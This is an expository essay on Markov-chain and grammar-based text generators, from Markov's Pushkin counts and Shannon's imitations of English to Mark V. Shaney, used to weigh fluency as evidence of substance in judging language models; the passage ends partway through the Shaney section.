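# Markov-chain text generators and automatic paper generators as precedents for judging language models

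## Text generators, fluency and substance

Programmers have been writing text generators, programs that output prose, since at least the 1960s, often as jokes. In the 1980s, one such program posted to online discussion groups under the human-sounding name Mark V. Shaney. SCIgen, which dates from 2005, generates fake computer-science papers, some of which conferences have accepted. People cite these programs in arguments about large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems. They argue that if a program that plainly understood nothing could pass for a human author decades ago, fluent output is poor evidence of competence now. Whether that follows depends on how each generator worked and what tests it passed.

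### Choosing the next word

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a list of probabilities. In their example, the word after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 selects "the", and the other words have their own ranges above that. If the draw selects "all", the program adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the word after "so long and thanks for all" ("the" now has 0.77), and draws again. It can repeat this indefinitely.

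The loop is the same whether the probabilities are tallied by hand or computed in a data centre. The simplest way to get them is to count which words follow which. Stanford's *Generative models for text*, a lecture for an introductory statistics course, does this with "I came, I saw, I conquered" as the entire source text. "I" occurs three times, followed once each by "came", "saw" and "conquered", so each of those words gets a probability of 1/3. After "came" or "saw", the next word is always "I". The source text ends after "conquered", so the generator can stop there too. Starting from "I", it produces strings such as "I saw I came I conquered".

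This generator is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on a fixed number of the most recent steps. Here, each word depends only on the one before it, because long sequences of words occur too rarely to give reliable counts. To predict the next word by counting what follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", one would need to find that exact opening many times, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences.

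A run of *n* consecutive letters or words is an n-gram. A bigram has two, a trigram three. The order of a Markov chain is the number of preceding letters or words on which the next one depends, so bigram counts give a chain of order 1 and trigram counts a chain of order 2. For a chain of order *k*, the estimate is a fraction:

P(next word | last *k* words) = count(last *k* words, then next word) / count(last *k* words)

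Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, take an example from Tony Blair's speeches as British prime minister. "Majority of" occurs 246 times in them and "majority of people" 69 times. A chain of order 2 that has just output "majority of" therefore continues with "people" with probability 69/246, or 0.28. (The three call this a first-order calculation, against their own definition. The labels are easy to get wrong.)

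The founding paper of the field sets a bigger trap. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, built a series of imitations of English and numbered them by the length of the run whose frequencies he used. His labels run one higher than the modern ones:

| Shannon's label | What the next letter depends on | Frequencies needed | Order in modern usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Nothing; all 27 symbols are equally likely | None | No separate name |
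| First-order | Nothing, though common letters are likelier | Single letters | 0 |
| Second-order | The one letter before it | Bigrams | 1 |
| Third-order | The two letters before it | Trigrams | 2 |

Raising the order of a Markov generator improves its prose, but when the source text is small, output that sounds very good is mostly copied. Even Shakespeare's works are small for this purpose. They contain 884,647 words with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10^17 different four-word sequences, nearly all of which never occur. A generator using four-word counts from Shakespeare has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one of the sentences that Jurafsky and Martin sampled from it, "It cannot be but so", comes straight out of *King John*. The Stanford lecture's generator, using the Gettysburg Address at order 3, output a whole sentence of Lincoln's word for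 word.

### Counts, grammars and neural networks

A table of n-gram counts records how often each short run of words occurred in some source text, but nothing about longer runs. Markov text therefore fits together a few words at a time, but its sentences as a whole don't make a coherent point, which is why Labbé and colleagues think people can spot it easily.

A hand-written grammar contains sentence patterns and word lists. It is usually a context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand a symbol such as SENTENCE into words and further symbols until only words are left. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, derive "a flight" from the symbol for a noun phrase. One rule rewrites that symbol as a determiner followed by a nominal, another rewrites the nominal as a noun, and the word lists supply "a" and "flight". "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol regardless of what stands next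 to it. Attaching a probability to each rule turns the grammar into a generator.

A toy grammar from Labbé and colleagues imitates Churchill's most famous speech. Its basic clause is "We shall ___ in the ___", with six equally likely verbs for the first blank and six equally likely places for the second. The sentence ends with probability 1/4 after each clause, so the average sentence has four clauses. The grammar can produce "we shall sing in the air, we shall dig in the oceans" because no rule connects the verb with the place. The output is still always grammatical and keeps the speech's cadence, because a person wrote both into the rules. SCIgen applies the same method to entire research papers. Labbé and colleagues say that its hand-made elements make the papers look natural, and that the jargon makes the text particularly misleading for readers who do not know the subject.

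A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. In training, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the network, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Markov generators and large language models both use the probability of the next item given the previous *k*. The Stanford lecture makes this comparison and explains that a Markov generator gets the probability by counting, while a large language model gets it from a deep neural network.

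A large language model can take tens or hundreds of thousands of words as context. Almost no context of that length has occurred before, so the model cannot rely on counts of which words followed it and has to generalise from similar text. Jurafsky and Martin argue that good prediction then requires a good deal besides grammar. To give a high probability to the right word after "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. Developers also add further stages of training, including one on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. Building an n-gram table or SCIgen involves no equivalent of that stage. Testing is needed to find out how competent the resulting model is, because the fact that it picks one word after another does not settle the question.

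### Fluency and substance

Text is fluent if it is grammatical, in the right style and locally coherent, whether or not it says anything true or useful. Substance is what the text offers apart from its style, such as a true claim, a valid proof, a real experiment or a working method.

Linguists have long kept grammar and meaning apart. Lecture slides such as the University of Delaware's *Context Free Grammars* (2012) still teach the point with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical and means nothing. But an absurd sentence makes the problem look easier than it is. Take an invented one that makes perfect sense:

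> We ran the new cache on 64 servers, and median response time fell by 38%.

If an engineer did this and measured the result, the sentence reports a real experiment. If a grammar drew "64" from one list and "38" from another, it reports nothing. The words are the same in both cases, and so is the fluency. Nobody can separate the two by reading the sentence more carefully. Somebody has to go and look at the servers. (The reverse happens as well: an engineer with poor English may describe the same experiment in a sentence that is painful to read, and the experiment is none the worse for it.)

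The early generators were designed only to produce fluent text. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting a message, and his imitations of English reproduce only the statistics of the language.

Readers use fluency as a sign of substance, and with human authors they had some reason to. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing went with higher scientific merit in manuscripts written without a large language model, but with lower merit in those written with the help of one. Promotional language showed the same pattern. The study measured merit by the opinions of other scientists, so it does not establish which papers were right. It is still decent evidence that a shortcut many editors and reviewers relied on has stopped working.

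### What it means to pass

People use phrases like "passed for human" and "fooled the experts" to describe the results of at least three kinds of test that have little in common.

A text generator can be judged by the impression it makes on a reader. In the best-known version of this test, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a person questions a human and a computer and tries to work out which is which. The outcome depends on the reader at least as much as on the program. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by making simple substitutions in whatever the user had typed. Jurafsky and Martin recount that users had very personal conversations with it, and that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. The users' behavior is striking, but it doesn't show that ELIZA was good at therapy.

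Another test is acceptance by a venue, meaning a journal, a conference or a publisher's database. Acceptance can be stronger evidence than a reader's impression, because experts are supposed to read the paper first. Sometimes they do, but a venue can also accept a paper after someone glances at the abstract, or without anyone opening the file. Labbé and colleagues write that peer review had *supposedly* selected the generated papers in publishers' databases. We need evidence about how a venue reviewed a paper to know whether an expert read it and believed it.

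Some checks do not depend on the prose, such as running the code, repeating the experiment or checking the proof. A computer can verify every step of a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language built for the purpose. These checks have limits. A person still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the paper's claim, and a repeated experiment can confirm a number without settling how to interpret it.

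### The likelihood ratio

How far should a pass move anyone's opinion? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds. If one submission in five has substance, the odds that a given submission has it are 1 to 4 before any test. After a pass they become:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(passes | substance) / P(passes | no substance)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the pass is if the paper has substance than if it has none.

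Some invented numbers show how much tests can differ in the evidence a pass provides. Suppose 20% of the papers submitted to a venue are sound, and the venue accepts 90% of sound papers and 60% of nonsense. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. Now suppose a proof checker passes 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. From the same starting point, a pass multiplies the odds by 90, to 90:4, which raises the probability to about 96%. The venue and the checker both pass 90% of good work, so the difference comes entirely from how much bad work they pass.

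The invented venue rejects 10% of sound papers and 40% of nonsense, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability that a paper is sound from 20% to about 6%. A lax venue's rejections can therefore carry more information than its acceptances. If a test passes everything, a pass has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged and is not evidence against the paper.

A reader's approval is evidence of substance only to the extent that the reader approves sound papers more often than nonsense. How often nonsense gets approved depends on the kind in circulation. An editor who rejects every page of Markov text may well accept a SCIgen paper. As generators become more fluent, a reader's impression therefore becomes weaker evidence, unless readers become more discerning at the same rate. A proof checker's verdict remains equally strong evidence because its result doesn't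 depend on the prose.

A hoax paper tests how a venue handles nonsense and little else. One acceptance proves that the venue sometimes accepts nonsense of that kind. Estimating how often also requires counting the rejections, which anecdotes tend to leave out. For each earlier generator that passed for human, we should therefore ask what its success showed, and whether it showed this about the program, the people who read its output, or the venue that accepted it.

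## Markov's letter counts and Shannon's imitation English

### Vowels and consonants in Pushkin

Andrei Markov, the Russian mathematician after whom Markov chains are named, counted letters because of a quarrel about free will; he never generated any text. Brian Hayes tells the story in American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013). The quarrel was with Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician who had begun his education at a theological seminary. It concerned the law of large numbers, which in its simplest form means that the share of heads in a long run of fair coin tosses approaches one half. In 1902 Nekrasov argued that the law holds only for independent events and that crime figures and other social statistics obey it. He concluded that the individual acts behind those figures must be independent of each other, and therefore voluntary.

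Markov disputed the claim that the law of large numbers requires independence. In 1906 he proved that in a two-state system where each step depends on the one before, the share of time spent in each state still settles to a fixed value, provided that no transition is certain or impossible. He had no real example until January 1913, when he presented one to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg.

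The example was the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse, or about an eighth of the whole. Markov dropped the spaces and punctuation, sorted the letters into vowels and consonants, and counted with pencil and paper. He found 8,638 vowels, of which 1,104 came directly after another vowel and 7,534 after a consonant. The chance that a letter is a vowel is therefore 0.43 overall, but only 0.13 after a vowel (1,104 / 8,638) and 0.66 after a consonant (7,534 / 11,362). If neighbouring letters were independent, the sample would contain about 3,731 pairs of vowels, more than three times as many as Markov found. (Hayes tried the same job on an English translation and missed 62 of 248 vowel pairs.)

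The letters depend on each other, yet their averages are very steady. Markov cut the sequence into 200 blocks of 100 letters and counted the vowels in each. David Link, in *Traces of the Mouth* (2006), reports that these totals followed the bell-shaped normal distribution and varied much less than totals from independent letters would. They varied less because a vowel makes another vowel less likely, so an excess of vowels soon corrects itself. For a two-state chain, the variance of such totals is roughly the variance for independent letters multiplied by (1 + *d*) / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance of a vowel after a vowel minus the chance after a consonant. Here *d* is 0.13 − 0.66 = −0.53, so the multiplier is about 0.3. Nekrasov had to back down because steady averages do not imply independence.

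Markov wanted to check his theory, and Link notes that he did not comment on what the findings meant for language. He manipulated the text in only one way, writing the letters row by row into a table and reading them off down the columns. This broke the dependence between neighbouring letters and gave him a statistical control to compare with the original. Hayes once wrote in *Scientific American* that Markov was asking how far the poem "remains Pushkin's when the letters are scrambled". He had not read any of Markov's work at the time, and his 2013 article partly corrects the claim.

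Counts like these can be used to generate sequences. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, fitted a four-state chain to *Onegin* in a vowel/consonant coding like Markov's, and the chain reproduces several statistical features of the original sequence. But its output is a string of Vs and Cs, so no reader would mistake it for Pushkin's writing.

### Shannon's six imitations

Markov calculated probabilities from a text. A generator does the reverse and produces text from probabilities, which Shannon did by hand in 1948. His imitations of English progress in six steps, four made of letters and two of words. The table shows the start of each sample. The figures on the right, from Shannon's 1951 follow-up article *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measure how uncertain the next letter is at each step.

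| Shannon's label | Start of the output | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order, letters | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ | 4.76 |
| First-order, letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS | 4.03 |
| Second-order, letters | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE | 3.32 |
| Third-order, letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT | 3.1 |
| First-order, words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT | 2.14 |
| Second-order, words | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER | Not calculated |

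Shannon drew each word in the first-order word sample independently, according to its frequency in English. In the second-order sample, each word depended on the one before it.

Shannon made the first two samples with a book of random numbers and, for the second, a table of letter frequencies. For the others he used an ordinary book. To imitate letter pairs, he opened it at random, picked a letter on the page and wrote it down. Then he turned to another page, read until he came to the same letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He looked for that new letter on a third page, and so on. This method avoids counting letter pairs, because if H follows T in a third of the cases in the book, it will also follow about a third of the Ts found this way. For the last sample he searched for whole words and copied the word that came next. The next step would have been to search for pairs of words,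 but he stopped because the labour "becomes enormous". Programs such as Mark V. Shaney later automated the search.

Shannon observed that his samples resemble English over about twice the range used to make them. The sample built from pairs of letters contains plausible runs of four letters, and the one built from pairs of words contains runs of four or more words that would fit easily into a sentence. He called one ten-word run, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", "not at all unreasonable". He chose the best stretch of a single short sample, and a few words later the text reads "the time of who ever told the problem for an unexpected". The phrases were mostly grammatical even though the procedure contained no rules of grammar.

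Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs, which depends on how predictable the messages are. Morse code already exploits predictability by giving E, the most common letter, the shortest signal, a single dot. To calculate how much capacity could be saved, Shannon needed a mathematical description of the source of the messages, and he used a Markov chain. He included the imitations to make it believable that a chain could represent English, not to produce text for people to read.

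His measure of unpredictability is entropy. If the possible next letters have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. With 27 equally likely symbols, the formula gives log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits, and the figure falls as the chain takes in more of the structure of English. Redundancy is the proportion by which the entropy falls short of its maximum. In 1948 Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at about 50%, counting only statistical effects that reach across eight letters or fewer. By this measure, the language determines half of what people write and the writer chooses the other half. With no redundancy, every grid of letters would be a valid crossword, but too much redundancy would make large crosswords impossible. Shannon calculated that they are just about possible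 at 50%.

### Guessing the next letter

Tables of letter frequencies stopped at runs of three, so Shannon could not calculate how much a longer stretch of text helps with prediction. In his 1951 article, he used a person instead of a table. He reasoned that anyone who speaks English has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, and uses it to correct misprints or finish someone else's sentence.

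In the simplest version of the experiment, the subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, is told whether the guess is right and what the letter is if not, and goes on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In another version, the subject keeps guessing until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of attempts. Out of 102 symbols, 79 took one attempt and eight took more than five.

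The list of how many guesses each letter took contains the same information as the text. An exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from the list by guessing that many times at each position. The numbers are much easier to analyse than the letters, since most of them are 1s.

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters each from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed every letter, with the help of frequency tables and a dictionary. A similar test gave the subject 100 letters of preceding text. First guesses were right 36% of the time with two letters known, 60% with fourteen and 80% with a hundred. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that took *i* attempts, the entropy of the text lies between two sums over *i*:

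Σ *i* (*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

With 100 letters of context, the entropy estimate ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon settled on about one bit, which raised his estimate of the redundancy of English to roughly 75%.

The estimate is rough. All the samples came from one book, and Shannon found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess. Sampling error sometimes makes the upper bound rise when the subject knows more letters, which cannot happen with perfect data. His proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser. Even so, the gap between one bit and the 3.1 bits of the third-order letter chain is far too wide to be noise. A chain that uses only the previous two letters cannot capture most of what makes English predictable to a reader.

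### Remembering nonsense

In *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material*, Miller and Selfridge (1950) used memory to test how much of the experience of reading prose short-range structure accounts for. They needed word-by-word nonsense at higher orders than Shannon had managed, and like him they used people to avoid working from frequency tables.

To build a second-order passage, they gave someone a common word such as "the" and asked for a sentence containing it. They wrote down the word that came directly after "the", showed only that new word to another person, and repeated this until the passage was long enough. For higher orders, each person saw several words and used them in a sentence, and the word that followed them was added to the passage. The next person saw the same words without the oldest one, plus the new word. Their numbering matches Shannon's, so each contributor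 to a fifth-order passage saw four words.

They made passages of the second, third, fourth, fifth and seventh orders in this way. For the first order they scrambled words from the other passages, and for order zero they drew words at random from a list of the 30,000 most common in English. The eighth and last level was real prose from fiction and biography. They made two full sets, each with passages of 10, 20, 30 and 50 words at every level. Twenty people, mostly students at Harvard and Radcliffe, listened to recordings read in a near monotone and wrote down what they remembered. The score was the percentage of words recalled, in any order.

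Recall improved as the order rose, but stopped improving well before the passages made sense. For ten-word passages, it improved little beyond the second order. People remembered twenty-word passages of third-order nonsense as well as real prose, and fifty-word passages as well as real prose at the fifth order. One fifth-order passage contains the words "to earn our living by working towards a goal for his team". Miller and Selfridge called it gibberish and reported that such material was as easy to recall as a passage from a novel. They concluded that meaningful prose is easy to learn because it preserves familiar short-range associations, and "not because it is meaningful per se".

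That conclusion is a bit stronger than the experiment allows. The real prose had harder vocabulary, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of meaning. One extract is about Archimedes studying in Alexandria, while the nonsense is full of movies, dinner and going home. The order-zero lists also had hard words, such as "obeisance" and "dowager", so part of the first improvement may come from easier words. People also heard the passages of each length in a fixed sequence, from random words up to real prose, so practice may have helped with the later ones, though it can hardly explain why real prose, which came last, did no better than the fifth order. Miller and Selfridge attributed most of the irregularities to peculiarities of the lists and wanted several more sets.

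Recalling words is also very different from following an argument, and the experiment did not test whether anyone mistook the nonsense for meaningful prose. It does show that four words of context can be enough to make nonsense as easy to remember as real prose. A reader who judges a text by how easily it reads is responding largely to structure of that length. Every word in the passages came from a person who had just made up a sensible sentence, so the passages were not purely statistical, and people were probably a better source than any table of counts available in 1950.

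### Nested clauses and green ideas

By the mid-1950s some researchers hoped that these approximations might lead to a theory of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they could not. He raised two objections in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and repeated the better-known one in his book *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

One objection concerns nesting. Chomsky considered any device that has a finite number of internal states and outputs a word as it moves from one state to the next. A Markov chain on words is a device of this kind, in which the state is simply the last few words. English has pairs of words that belong together across a distance, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", and whole sentences can go between them, including sentences with pairs of their own:

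> If either the boiler is broken or the timer is wrong, then the house will be cold.

Suppose a sentence opens *m* such pairs, one inside another, before closing any of them. Each opening is "if" or "either", so there are 2ᵐ possible sequences of openings, and each requires a different sequence of closings. The device must be in a different state for each one, or it will sometimes close a pair with the wrong word. So it needs at least 2ᵐ states, which is 1,024 for ten pairs and over a million for twenty. English grammar sets no limit on the nesting, so no finite number of states is enough.

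Chomsky conceded that a finite device could generate a language if its sentences had a maximum length, since the device could simply list them all. But he thought it would be too complicated to be of much use.

Markov chains fail much sooner, even on sentences without nesting. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, a long reply to Chomsky, the computer scientist Peter Norvig gives the example of "I never, ever, ever … fiddle around" and "She never, ever, ever … fiddles around". Once there are more copies of "ever" than the chain has words of context, it cannot determine which form of the verb to use. A finite device that isn't a chain can do so, with one state for "I" and another for "she". Extending the chain's context soon becomes impractical. By Norvig's count, even two words of context require 10¹⁵ probabilities if the vocabulary has 100,000 words.

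Miller and Selfridge's passages contain the same failure. Their longest fifth-order passage ends with "he should not tell me the reason why you are is evident", which is ungrammatical even though each run of five words in it is fine. The person who supplied "is" saw only "reason why you are", which "is" can follow, and not the earlier "tell me", which already had "the reason" as its object.

So this objection applies to every Markov chain on words as a theory of English, because such a theory should cover all grammatical sentences and exclude everything else. But a program that only has to pass for a writer can rely on short sentences, and may get some long ones right by chance.

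The other objection uses "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that means nothing. Chomsky compared it with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words of the first sentence had ever occurred together, but English speakers still read it with the normal intonation of a sentence and read the reversal as a list of unrelated words. He argued that a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds, since neither would appear in its data. He concluded that how often a string of words occurs has no general relation to whether it is grammatical.

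Norvig checked the factual part of the argument and found that neither sentence seems to have been in print before 1955, but every pair of neighbouring words had been. The argument would have a problem even if those pairs had never appeared. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that it assumes, without saying so, that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Models based on raw counts do this, but statisticians already had ways of reserving some probability for unseen events, now known as smoothing. I. J. Good published one in 1953 that he and Alan Turing had devised.

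Pereira then put the two sentences to a model. It predicts each word from the one before it, as Shannon's second-order word sample does, but by way of 16 hidden classes:

P(next word | last word) = Σ over classes *c* of P(*c* | last word) × P(next word | *c*)

The last word determines how likely each class is, and each class has its own probabilities for the next word. The program finds the classes itself using expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the class behind each pair of words in the training text and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates. If "green" is followed by much the same words as other adjectives, the program will link it to the same classes, and can then give "ideas" a reasonable probability after "green" even if the pair never occurred in the training text. The classes also keep the model small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it has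 about 3.2 million probabilities, whereas a full table of word pairs would have ten billion.

After training on newspaper text, the model made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order. Norvig wondered whether Chomsky's example had appeared in the newspapers, so he repeated the test with books from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder, with simple smoothing and no classes, but the ratio was still about 10,000 to 1.

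This refutes the claim that no statistical model could tell the two sentences apart, but it doesn't make probability a test of grammar. Both sentences remain extremely improbable, and a model that uses only the previous word may well assign a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence made of common phrases, like the one about the reason why you are, than to a grammatical one made of strange phrases. Pereira claimed only that a simple model could meet Chomsky's "particular challenge".

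His reply doesn't answer the nesting objection. Sixteen classes improve the estimate of what follows a given word, but the model still bases that estimate on that one word alone. Norvig also accepts the objection, but stresses that it applies to chains and not to probabilistic models in general. For example, a context-free grammar with probabilities attached to its rules can open a pair, put a whole sentence inside it and close it correctly.

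Pereira adds that Markov models also miss some clues to a word's meaning. A reader who sees "stocks" and "bonds" in the same paragraph knows that the bonds are not chemical, but a Markov model cannot connect the two words if they are far apart. He writes that the probabilistic grammars of 2000 shared this weakness because they too treated the parts of a text as largely independent of each other.

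## Mark V. Shaney and the first Markov text programs

### From the bookshelf to the computer

Shannon's method of generating text required only a book and a lot of patience, so it was an obvious job for a computer. It is uncertain who first programmed one to do it. *A Brief History of Markov Chains*, an online timeline, lists no clear case before 1976 of a program that took its probabilities from one text and used them to write another, though it ends with the question "Am I missing something here?" Lejaren Hiller and Robert Baker came close in 1963 with *Computer Cantata*, in which singers performed strings of speech sounds generated by a Markov program. In 1968 the artist Hiroshi Kawano wrote that the method had already produced many works of literature and music, but the sample of text he gave was Shannon's.

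HAKMEM, a collection of programming tricks from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, contains an earlier case. Newman (1990), in *HAKMEM (well, the pieces I have anyway)*, dates the collection to 29 February 1972. In item 176, Bill Gosper describes a procedure that takes the last three letters typed, finds a random place in a text where they occur, types the letter that comes next there, and repeats. This is Shannon's search through the book, but it matches three letters instead of one. Gosper gives the output "BANANANANANANANA...", though the timeline wrongly records that he gave none. The program was therefore running four years before the timeline's first clear case.

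William Bennett's textbook *Scientific and Engineering Problem-Solving with the Computer* (1976) includes a program and much longer samples of its output. *Correlation Matrices*, which appears to come from its fourth chapter, uses 28 symbols (the letters, the space and the apostrophe). Bennett counted how often each symbol followed each other one in the dialogue of Act III of *Hamlet*, about 35,000 characters. He explained the program by imagining monkeys at typewriters. After a space, the monkey gets a typewriter with 6,934 keys, of which 627 are As and 329 are Bs, matching the counts for the starts of words. It hits one key, then gets the typewriter for the letter it has just typed. The output begins "AROABLON MERMAMBECRYONSOUR". Using Italian, German and French counts, the program produced very few real words, but anyone who has seen the languages can tell which output is which.

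Bennett also made a sample from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Gold Bug", and found it remarkable that the same obscenity appeared in the second line of both English samples. He suggested that its letters form a very common sequence in ordinary words. But the two samples run nearly in parallel from the first letter, so the program probably drew the same random numbers both times.

The timeline calls Bennett's work an independent invention, on the grounds that he mentions neither Shannon nor Markov. That looks wrong, because the chapter *Correlation Matrices*, which is very probably Bennett's, refers to "the Shannon digram". In *The Monkey Writer Gang*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Steier (2013) recalled "second-order Italian monkeys" from an article Bennett had published there 36 years earlier, and the same monkeys appear in the chapter.

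Brian Hayes brought Bennett's method to a much larger audience in *Scientific American* in November 1983, and his results included a garbled passage of William Faulkner. In 1984 the literary critic Hugh Kenner and the computer scientist Joseph O'Rourke published a program called Travesty, with its source code, in *Byte*, a magazine for microcomputer users. Neil Rubenking, a programmer in San Francisco, took the idea from the two magazines and wrote Brekdown in 1985. Jacket2's *Mr Rubenking's Breakdown* explains that the user chose a "chunk" of two to seven characters, and the program picked each new character from those that had followed the same chunk in the source.

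### Two words to choose a third

Most of these programs worked with letters. Mark V. Shaney, whose name is a pun on "Markov chain", worked with whole words and chose each one based on the two before it. A. K. Dewdney's *Scientific American* column *A potpourri of programmed prose and prosody* (1989) describes the method. The program first records which words follow each pair of neighbouring words in a source text, and how often. To write, it looks up the last two words of its output, picks one of the recorded followers at random in proportion to the counts, and adds it. It then repeats the process with the new last two words. This is a chain of order 2, though many descriptions number it as Shannon would have and call it third-order.

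Here is a source text of 21 words:

> I took my dog to the vet. I took my sister to the dance. She took my dog to the park.

It contains 19 overlapping triples, beginning with "I took my", "took my dog" and "my dog to". Sorting them by their first two words gives the whole table:

| Last two words | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| I took | my (1) |
| took my | dog (2/3), sister (1/3) |
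| my dog | to (1) |
| my sister | to (1) |
| dog to | the (1) |
| sister to | the (1) |
| to the | vet. (1/3), dance. (1/3), park. (1/3) |
| the vet. | I (1) |
| vet. I | took (1) |
| the dance. | She (1) |
| dance. She | took (1) |
| She took | my (1) |

Suppose the program starts with "I took". The only possible next word is "my". At "took my", a random number below 0.67 selects "dog". The program draws 0.81 and adds "sister". The next two words, "to" and "the", are forced. At "to the" it draws 0.12, which falls in the first third, and adds "vet." The result is:

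> I took my sister to the vet.

The program treats punctuation as part of the word, so the full stop comes with "vet." The next word, "I", has a capital letter and starts a new sentence. Nothing in the program refers to sentences or grammar, yet Dewdney estimated that about half of Mark V. Shaney's sentences were grammatical. If the program reaches "the park." it has to stop, since nothing follows that pair in the source. *Markov Chain Algorithm*, a set of programming notes, deals with this by putting a dummy word at each end of the text, so the program has a definite place to start and finish.

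Starting from "I took", the program can produce six different first sentences. Two of them, about the dog at the vet and the sister at the dance, are in the source and have probabilities of 2/9 and 1/9. So two times out of three the program writes a sentence that is not in the source. It cannot match the passenger to the destination, because it uses the same entry for "to the" whoever is going.

The linguist Mark Liberman wonders in *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (Language Log, 2026) whether the program was really this simple, since language models of the time used smoothing. It probably was, because Dewdney describes a plain table of frequencies, and smoothing would have made the output worse by allowing combinations that never occurred in the source.

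### More context, more copying

Giving the program more context fixes the sister's trip. At order 3, only "dance." follows "sister to the" in the table, so she no longer goes to the vet, though the dog can still go to either the vet or the park. At order 6, every run of six words in the source occurs just once, so the program can only copy the text from wherever it starts. Its output is sensible because the three sentences it copies are sensible.

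The same is true of larger texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or 10¹², possible triples, and a text of a million words contains at most one in a million of them. Most of the missing triples are gibberish, but a great many are ordinary English that the text happens not to contain, and the table does not distinguish them from gibberish. Each extra word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by 10,000, so covering the same fraction of four-word sequences would take ten billion words.

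Letters form fewer combinations than words do. Bennett's 28 symbols allow 784 pairs and 21,952 triples, and only about 291 of the pairs occurred appreciably often in the act of *Hamlet* he used. But there are 17 million possible runs of five, and Bennett thought it hard to go much beyond triples on the computers of the day.

A long run of words usually occurs only once in the source, so only one word can follow it. The program adds that word and drops the oldest one from its context, which leaves another run from the same passage that probably has only one continuation too. It keeps copying until it reaches a run that also occurs elsewhere, where it may jump to the other passage. Raising the order makes the copied stretches longer and the jumps rarer. The sense within a stretch comes from its original writer, and nothing in the program makes one stretch support the next.

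Programming Praxis' *Mark V. Shaney* (2009) reproduces a post that shows both effects at order 2. One sentence begins "Joining Mensa was something I did him one better", where two unrelated remarks meet at the words "I did". The words "I did him one better. I wore a dress skirt a day for" appear twice, followed first by "one week" and then by "a 2 year relationship". The program would be unlikely to repeat thirteen words in a row if it had many choices along the way, so most of the passage was probably copied from a single post.

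In *The Practice of Programming*, a textbook quoted in *Using a Markov chain to generate readable nonsense*, Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike call two words of context "a good compromise" for English.

### The newcomer on net.singles

Pike was one of three Bell Labs researchers behind Mark V. Shaney. Don Mitchell wrote the original Markov code and showed it to Pike and Bruce Ellis with the *Tao Te Ching* as the source text. Dewdney credits the finished program to Ellis, while other accounts credit both Ellis and Pike. In 1984 they ran it on posts from net.singles, a Usenet discussion group where scientists, programmers and graduate students talked about dating, makeup and relationships, and posted the output there under Shaney's name.

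Some of the results were very funny. One Shaney post included a wish that people met "on a professional basis" would shave their arms, followed by a sentence about a conference that ended "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt." The program's table had presumably joined a sentence about spending an evening with a person to one about taking something with a grain of salt, because both contained the words "with a".

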